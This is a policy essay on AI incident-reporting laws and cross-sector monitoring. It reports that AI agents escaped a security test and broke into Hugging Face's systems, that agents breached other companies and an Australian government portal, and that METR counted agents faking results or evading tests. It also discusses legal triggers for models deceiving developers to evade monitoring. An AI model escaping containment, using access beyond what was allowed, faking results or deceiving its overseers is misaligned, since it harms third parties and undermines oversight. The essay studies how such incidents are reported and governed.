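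Article 73 did not apply to the breach because the agents were not a high-risk system under the Act. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the breach had to be reported under the duty on general-purpose models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) doubt that it had to. Nobody died or was injured, and the breach did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

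*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The second claim is hard to dispute. In this case, the agents broke into another company's production systems, which almost anyone would call a cybersecurity breach. If agents escaped from a test and moved around the internet without breaking into anything, containment would have failed in the same way, but the case for a report would be much weaker.

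The Act also exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers have argued this exemption covers testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming this, because the Act may cover models that they never release. If the exemption does cover escapes from tests, the Act does not apply to the most capable models while their safeguards are off, even though it is meant to address systemic risk.

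The Commission may soon have to take a position. It could not enforce these rules during the breach because its powers began on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Constantin reports that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, the questions cover how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

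### California's four triggers

California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four triggers:

| Trigger | The Hugging Face breach |
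|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | Far below |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
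| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only the last trigger can apply before anyone is harmed. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine its conditions one by one in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve their task. The breach arguably happened outside a test designed to provoke an attack on a real company, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

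Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only if a model was deceptive and the risk had increased, yet a regulator often needs the facts in the report to decide whether either is true. This seems to me the law's main defect as a monitoring tool. Even when a report is due, it has to include little more than the date and a short summary.

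The threshold resulted partly from bargaining. California's lawmakers narrowed an earlier requirement to report hacking so that it applies only when there is physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

SB 53, California's law requiring reports of AI incidents, had been in force for three months by April 2026, when some researchers still wrote that no jurisdiction outside the EU had such a requirement. Their claim was not quite right even before SB 53 took effect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that both China and the EU had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and US regulators had been collecting reports on self-driving cars and medical devices for years. It is fairer to say that few places require reports, and that California's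 law has so far required none for the escapes that became public in 2026. Fischer and Presta write that no such escape has clearly met the state definition.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. An earlier version of the New York bill would have required reports when there was only a potential for serious harm, but the final law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, the Hugging Face breach probably would not have had to be reported in New York even if it had happened in January 2027.

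The RAISE Act also creates a state office to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the office will miss many incidents because the law covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. An agent's risk depends more on its tools, its autonomy and where it is used. Developers of open-weight models can't see incidents on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover everyone in the supply chain.

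### Washington's demand and its voluntary practices

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes three steps the US federal government quickly took in October 2026, after Anthropic's report on its models' unintended actions. The White House's new task force on AI said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

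The voluntary practices have the most useful definitions of any regime so far. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

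By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was clearly a control incident. The OpenAI team probably saw another in late May, or at least a near miss, since agents had reached the internet despite a restriction. A report at that point would have come about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But no company has to follow the practices, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such escapes. The White House's demand has political force, perhaps considerable, but no specified penalty.

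Congress could change this. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### Near misses, deployers and many small harms

| Regime | Who must report | Near misses | Do many small harms add up? |
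|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider, but a deployer must alert the provider and the authorities | No | Sometimes, for large-scale breaches of rights |
| EU, general-purpose models | Provider | No | Sometimes, under the same definition |
| California, New York and Illinois | Developer | Only some cases of deception | No |
| US federal practices | Nobody | Yes, voluntarily | Outside their scope |

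The state laws place no duty on a hospital, bank or utility that uses a model. California lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, so a hospital could report one voluntarily, but most of the failures it is likely to see would not qualify.

None of these laws handles widespread minor harm well. Suppose a faulty update leads a lender's model to overcharge 100,000 borrowers by €50 each. The total is €5 million, but no borrower has suffered serious harm. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft would make a rights violation reportable if it interfered significantly with those rights on a large scale. One of the draft's examples is credit scoring that excludes people from certain places. The overcharging would therefore probably be reportable if it affected people from certain districts,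 but not if it affected borrowers at random.

Suppose a tool causes one extra serious injury a year at each of 300 hospitals. The total is six times California's figure of 50 people, but the injuries did not happen in a single incident, and the tool is probably not a frontier model. In the EU, each injury could be serious enough to report. However, to avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act leaves injuries from AI medical devices to the EU's device rules, which, like the FDA's, depend on somebody recognising that the software caused each injury.

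### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Not all of them would have helped equally in this case:

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A report on the events of late May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | No argument about whether tests count |
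| Require independent investigations of serious events | Outside scrutiny of OpenAI's response to the early signs |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI days earlier |
| Specify which data developers must keep | A guaranteed record for investigators |
| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | Less reason to wait for a complete account |
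| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Other developers could have searched for the same problem sooner |

Some evidence supports the last of these. Matias and Zhang point out that after the breach became public, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

Independent investigation is the most important of the seven. OpenAI let outside investigators in, though it had no obligation to. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's statement as reposted by beSpacific (2026). They looked mostly at the models' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The most important question for early detection is whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what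 it knew and when, and Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine it.

The NTSB, by contrast, could question the Washington controllers about warnings from 12 years before the collision. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants more than it got. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

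Even with GovAI's list, a wider reporting duty would apply only to what a company knows. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen the warning signs, but the people in charge of security had not understood them. A near-miss rule would have helped only if that team had known to report them. The federal definition is useful because an engineer can tell whether an agent crossed a boundary without judging how dangerous it was.

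### The case against wider duties

Reporting takes staff time, often in the middle of an emergency. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* calls the Commission's template for high-risk systems extensive and its deadlines short, and lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for companies that fail to comply. OpenAI can afford the lawyers, but a small supplier of hospital software may not be able to. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a brief notice first and a full report after the emergency, and letting companies combine less urgent events in periodic reports. This would address most of the concern about the burden on large developers, but it would help deployers less, because they would still need someone able to recognise an AI incident.

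Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the reported facts. Aviation deals with the problem through confidential reports, and GovAI's safe harbour would be a step in that direction. The protection would have to cover only the report, because if it also covered the underlying conduct, a company could escape liability for negligence by reporting it promptly.

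Companies may also respond by looking less hard for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a developer has a reason to do it poorly or not at all. Developers also have a reason to search their logs less thoroughly, since the one that searches most thoroughly will have the most to report.

The last objection is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports to handle. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, the first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but only four incidents proved serious. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If companies reported every flagged transcript, that would mean more than 255,000 reports per person. Nobody proposes this, but the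 figures suggest that the workload depends heavily on how a reportable incident is defined.

I think this argument supports setting a threshold carefully, but it is a weak case for keeping the present thresholds, which the year's most widely discussed AI incident did not clearly meet. Meanwhile, voluntary disclosure has been erratic. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI has since apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

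## What monitoring across the field would require

A reporting law, even a wide one, produces reports only of what companies have noticed. To find faults that no single company would notice, someone also has to know where each model runs, how much people use it, and who will respond if something looks wrong. Most of the necessary records have a counterpart somewhere, but usually in one sector or one country:

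| Part | What it records | Who would hold it | Nearest thing that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Which organisation uses which model and version, for what task, and the date of each change | Each sector's regulator | EU financial firms' registers of technology contracts, which don't show which model version was running |
| Exposure figures | Patients scored, loans decided, miles driven | Deployers, who send totals to the regulator | Self-driving cars' mileage in California |
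| Common event format | What happened, which version was running, and what harm followed or could have followed | A standards body | Voluntary US definitions from October 2026 |
| Protected reporting | Confidential accounts from staff and companies | A public body that can't punish anyone | NASA's scheme for aviation |
| Pooled performance data | Cases a model got right and wrong, by version | Deployers keep the records, and a coordinating centre gets the totals | Sentinel, for medicines |
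| Supplier map | Which suppliers each deployer depends on, and which suppliers those depend on | A cross-sector body | The EU's list of critical suppliers to finance |
| Cross-sector analysis | Patterns that appear in several sectors' data | The same body | The ESRB, for finance only |
| Rule on action | Who must respond to which warning, and by when | Regulators, with named contacts at providers and deployers | Automatic trading halts |

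### Where each model runs, and how much

The model version is the hardest entry in the regulator's register to keep up to date. Providers can change a model without changing its name or telling customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so a register that staff updated once a year would soon be wrong. It would be better for providers to attach a version code to every answer and for deployers to save that code with any decision the answer led to. The register could then be a monthly summary of those codes.

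The EU is planning a database of high-risk AI systems, but it will be much less detailed than monitoring across the field would require. Providers will have to list their systems. Public authorities will have to register their use of these systems, but private banks will not have to do so.

An inventory of deployed systems makes it possible to act on a fault found in one system wherever similar systems are in use. After a flood of data from a router helped to bring down the US air traffic network on 13 November 2026, the FAA switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers from the same maker, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). It could do this only because it knew where the routers were. A health regulator that learned of a faulty version of a hospital AI tool would have no list of the places using it.

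Exposure figures are useful only if someone can connect them with the other records. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments combine information on which products contain a model, how people use those products, and which incidents and other effects follow. For the model that leaves a medicine out of discharge summaries, an analyst could then calculate how many patients return per thousand summaries for each version. Neither the provider, the software company nor the hospitals could calculate this alone.

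### Reports that people can compare

With a common event format, investigators can recognise when two reports describe the same event. They can then estimate how many events nobody reported. Suppose nurses report 60 errors by a tool in a year, pharmacists report 50, and 30 errors appear in both sets. The nurses reported 30 of the pharmacists' 50, or 60%. If they also reported 60% of all errors, the total is about 100:

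```
total ≈ 60 × 50 / 30 = 100
```

The two groups reported 80 different errors between them, so about 20 went unreported. This estimate assumes that nurses and pharmacists notice errors independently. If both mostly notice the same obvious ones, the true total is higher.

The method needs reports from more than one kind of person. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim argue for wide coverage in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Pesticides are probably the closest parallel to AI, because they can harm people far from the farm that used them. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories contribute reports. Wide coverage can work very well. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive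 reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports come through one main system, but at least ten others add to it.

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven design choices, which are also useful for examining the main industry proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of the proposal in August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from security tests. The drafters include Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance has more than 120 members, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

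| Choice | Options | SAFE's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, employees, governments and others | Member organisations report to SAFE, and governments may observe |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, exposure to the outside world, near miss or harm | Incidents and certain near misses |
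| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary to join, but members agree to report |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Shared analysis and some published guidance |

The first choice is whether monitoring is meant for learning or accountability, and it affects most of the others. Wei and Heim found that monitoring systems rarely combine the two, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest running a separate system for each goal.

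Members of SAFE would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so the Hugging Face breach would have been reportable without the argument over deception and catastrophic risk that arose in California.

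Members would also have to preserve nine kinds of evidence after an incident, according to the AI company TinyFish (2026). These include prompts, a record of the agent's steps, the tools it used, its identity and permissions, and any human approvals. This evidence is well suited to reconstructing a break-in, but it would be much less useful for investigating a hospital tool that misses ill patients, because those errors show up in the patients' later diagnoses. The reportable events that Axios lists also don't include such errors.

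SAFE's backers compare it to NASA's scheme, but the incentives are different. US pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a penalty, while SAFE's members would have no formal legal protection. They would also report to an organisation set up by industry. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported his own mistake to NASA, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that no public institution fills NASA's role in SAFE. He proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing the lessons, with narrow, time-limited exceptions.

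Under the SAFE proposal, governance would be neutral so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings. That would help, but it would still be better for a public body to receive the reports, because some of SAFE's members will be suppliers whose failures it has to analyse. SAFE would also have only the information its members sent, whereas aviation regulators can check pilots' reports against radar.

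### The supplier map and the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Its software looks for signs of hacking, and the update was a small file that described new signs to look for. The file required 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

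Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, including $1.9 billion in health care and $1.2 billion in banking. Airlines, hospitals and banks have different regulators, and none of those regulators was responsible for identifying what the three sectors had in common.

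The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines, so a map of dependencies based on market share would have made this one look trivial. A useful map has to record what each organisation uses a product for and how its updates arrive. Many customers had set CrowdStrike's software to stay a version or two behind the latest to avoid untested changes, but the setting did not apply to the kind of file that caused the crash. A register of software versions would have shown a reassuring mixture, even though all of those versions failed.

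The map needs to extend beyond direct contracts, as a made-up example shows:

| Organisation | Has a contract with | Model inside the product | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Records company | X | 1 |
| Bank | Fraud-detection company | X | 2 |
| Power company | Maintenance company | Y | 1 |
| Airline | Scheduling company | X | 1 |

Each of the four contracts is with a different company, but a fault in model X would affect the hospital, the bank and the airline. A failure at cloud company 1 would affect every organization except the bank. A health regulator with a complete map of its own sector would see only the first row.

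A map could have led regulators to ask, years earlier, why so many essential services received the same CrowdStrike file at the same moment, though it could not have predicted CrowdStrike's bug. CrowdStrike now sends such files out in stages and lets customers delay them.

Staggered updates also make faults easier to detect. Suppose 300 hospitals use the discharge tool, and the provider updates 150 of them first. Each week, each group discharges 3,000 patients on blood thinners. If the old version leaves the medicine out of 6 summaries a week and the new one out of 21, an analyst who compares the groups would probably notice within a week or two, and the other 150 hospitals would never get the faulty version. If all 300 switched on the same day, the analyst could only compare one week with another, and something else might have changed in between.

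### Seven outages in six days

In July 2024, many people also blamed CrowdStrike for flights that a separate fault in Microsoft's cloud had grounded the evening before. It is easy to see one failure where there are two, and just as easy to miss a connection. In November 2026, US officials had to decide whether a whole series of outages was connected. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, describe seven:

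| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot | A hidden defect |
| 13 November | FAA | Air traffic network, which halted departures nationwide | Routers that did not work together |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Its own computer system | None given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
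| 17 November | Apple | App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Website and app sign-ins | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | NSA | A classified internal network | Maintenance |

On 18 November, the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) denied that a coordinated attack, a foreign state or any other malicious actor was behind the outages. The evidence officials gave Congress that day was mostly that they had found no signs of hacking. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that an FBI deputy director said the bureau's cyber teams had been involved "from day one" and had found none. Homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries were not responsible. He had earlier suggested on television that AI might have caused the halt to flights,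 based on conversations with technology executives he did not name.

This is decent evidence against an attack but much weaker evidence against a shared cause, because officials did not yet know why the largest outage had happened. Hanson reports that the FAA had traced the trouble to two sites by 15 November. But its network contractor, L3Harris, did not publish an explanation until 30 November, 17 days after the outage and 12 days after the officials testified. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's maker had said that its device worked as the installer had configured it. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) reports that on 1 December the head of the FAA added that a contractor had accidentally triggered the failure while trying to solve a network problem.

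Microsoft was quicker, publishing a first report by 16 November that traced the outage to a defect dormant since July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) followed on 20 November. The defect caused a failure only when planned maintenance, a shift of Teams traffic and the busiest hours in North America coincided, though these conditions were normal both individually and in combination.

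Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, denied that there was a common attacker but suggested something close to a common cause, saying that advances in technology were leading organisations to patch and upgrade their systems more often. He attributed the NSA's outage to patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had recently helped to find weaknesses in PHP. Microsoft's outage fits this explanation less well, since the company said that it did not stem from AI. Testing the explanation would require knowing how many patches organisations install each week and how many of those cause an outage. If the number of patches has doubled and the same share cause outages, we should expect twice as many outages.

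Without a record of ordinary weeks, nobody can tell whether seven outages in a week is unusual. If outages are independent and an average week has one of this size, a week with seven or more would happen by chance about once in 230 years. If an average week has three, most of which get little attention, it would happen about every seven months. Journalists also look harder for outages after a big one, so a cluster in the news may partly reflect closer coverage.

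With a supplier map and a shared log of updates, officials could have checked within hours whether the seven organisations had a component or a recent change in common. Mullin told Congress that he planned to ask companies, without pressuring them, to warn their customers before upgrades, which would be a small start on such a log.

### Who analyses, and who has to act

A cross-sector body has been proposed before. In 2024, PCAST's *Cyber Physical Resilience*, by the US president's science advisers, recommended a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory to study the strengths and weaknesses of US infrastructure. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, from August 2026, argues that the US AI sector still has no asset mapping or public-private coordination because the government does not formally recognise it as critical infrastructure. A new programme, ANCHOR-CI, may offer a way around this. According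 to CyberScoop, it lets the cybersecurity agency CISA call meetings quickly and add individual companies to existing critical sectors. But meetings help only after someone has noticed a threat, which requires analysts who look at the data every week.

Analysts also need an official who is obliged to consider their warnings. The Washington controllers had marked the place where the aircraft later collided, but they couldn't change the chart. A good rule would name the official who receives each kind of warning, set a deadline, and require written reasons if that official decides to do nothing.

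Officials can't wait for certainty, so the rule also has to indicate how strong a warning must be:

```
act if:  cost of acting  <  chance the warning is true × harm that acting would prevent
```

Suppose a warning is only 7% likely to be true, like the alarms in the power grid example, and acting on a true one would prevent €10 million of harm. Any response that costs less than €700,000 is then worthwhile. Returning to last month's version of a model would often be worthwhile. Switching off sepsis alerts at hundreds of hospitals might not be, because patients could die without them.

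The rule has to cover contractors too. During the November ground stop, the FAA's network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the two sites, but departures stayed halted for more than four hours. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy faulted the company for finding the problem too slowly. He later told Congress his department needed to watch its contractors more closely, according to AP's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

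### Privacy, trade secrets and a tempting target

Hospitals have good reason not to share their error counts, which could embarrass them or, when the counts are small, help identify patients. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Suppose one hospital has 3 errors to report and another has 1. They privately agree on a random number, say 500. The first adds it to its count and sends 503, and the second subtracts it and sends −499. The coordinating centre adds the two figures and learns that the total is 4, but not how many errors either hospital had. With more hospitals, every pair does the same.

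The drawback is that the centre can't break a total down afterwards. To keep numbers from cancelling out, as they did for the two hospitals, it has to ask for a separate total for each supplier and version, which again requires a register.

Trade secrets are harder to protect by removing names, because a supplier map needs names to be useful. Banks in the EU already give their supplier registers to the authorities without publishing them, so disclosure to a regulator is at least workable. Too much secrecy also does harm. US aviation protected its pooled data so carefully that some helicopter operators never learned of their own near misses.

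A central store is the more serious worry, because a map of shared suppliers would show an attacker which company to disable in order to stop hospitals and banks together. Governments can't promise to keep such a map safe. In November 2026, hackers breached an unclassified system at the CIA, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. Performance data can stay with deployers, and each regulator can keep its own sector's map, so that the central body holds only a list of the suppliers that appear in several sectors. An attacker would still want that list most. The best protection is to use it to get those suppliers to stagger their updates and to make sure their customers have an alternative, which would make the suppliers less rewarding targets.

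Monitoring software can itself become a shared weakness. CrowdStrike's monitoring software could crash Windows because it had deep access to each computer. Monitoring across the field can work from copies of records without that kind of access, so a hospital's tools would keep running if the monitoring failed.

### Indicators that firms learn to satisfy

Once a number affects a firm's reputation or its fines, the firm has a reason to improve the number instead of what it measures. Managers at the Washington tower discouraged reports that made the tower look bad. A hospital could raise its sepsis model's apparent accuracy by choosing a different definition of sepsis. If regulators ranked hospitals by reported near misses, the hospital that reported them most honestly might rank last.

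Part of the answer is to keep near-miss reports out of rankings and penalties, which is another reason for Wei and Heim's separate systems. Regulators can also check the numbers. If a firm leaves out 20% of its incidents and an auditor independently finds 20 incidents at random in its records, the chance that the firm had reported all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Such an audit takes less work than reviewing everything, and the firm can't prepare for it by improving one figure. But it works only if the records contain signs of an incident that the auditor can recognise, which is the same problem as with the missed tumour.

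### Detection or resilience

Some critics make a strong case for spending the money instead on resilience, meaning the ability to keep working, or recover quickly, when something fails. Operators in Spain had no time to respond to the final rise in voltage, and a trading halt helped end the Flash Crash even though no one knew its cause. Other airlines that used CrowdStrike recovered days sooner than Delta, whose crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the disruption. A better scheduling system would have helped Delta far more than an earlier warning.

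Several recent US proposals favor this approach. The science advisers wanted minimum goals for essential services, so that operators would know what they had to keep delivering in a crisis. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that resilience should be a central objective of AI security policy. In their resilience agenda, published that December, Pendleton and colleagues predict that AI will displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in when it fails. They also expect remedies to become harder and more expensive once infrastructure depends on AI. They compare this with the experience of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

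Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that monitoring should come before adoption. He runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But his point that attackers are already inside some industrial networks is hard to dispute. An operator who can't detect them has no reason to start an emergency plan.

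Whether earlier detection or a backup system helps more depends on how a system fails. Total harm is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the number of days until someone stops it. When a system crashes, people notice within minutes. If repairs take three days, perfect detection might save five minutes, or about 0.1% of the total. But suppose a model gives wrong answers unnoticed for ten weeks and then takes a day to fix. Finding the fault after two weeks would prevent nearly 80% of the harm. A backup system would prevent none of the harm before the fault was found, because nobody would have switched to it.

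Most of the money for outages should therefore go to resilience, and most of the money for silent errors, the more distinctive danger of AI, to detection. A regulator with a small budget should start with the register, the supplier map and staggered updates, because these help with both problems. It should then pool performance data, beginning with tools whose mistakes take weeks or months to become obvious. Statistical early-warning signals of collapse can wait until someone has tested them on years of ordinary data.
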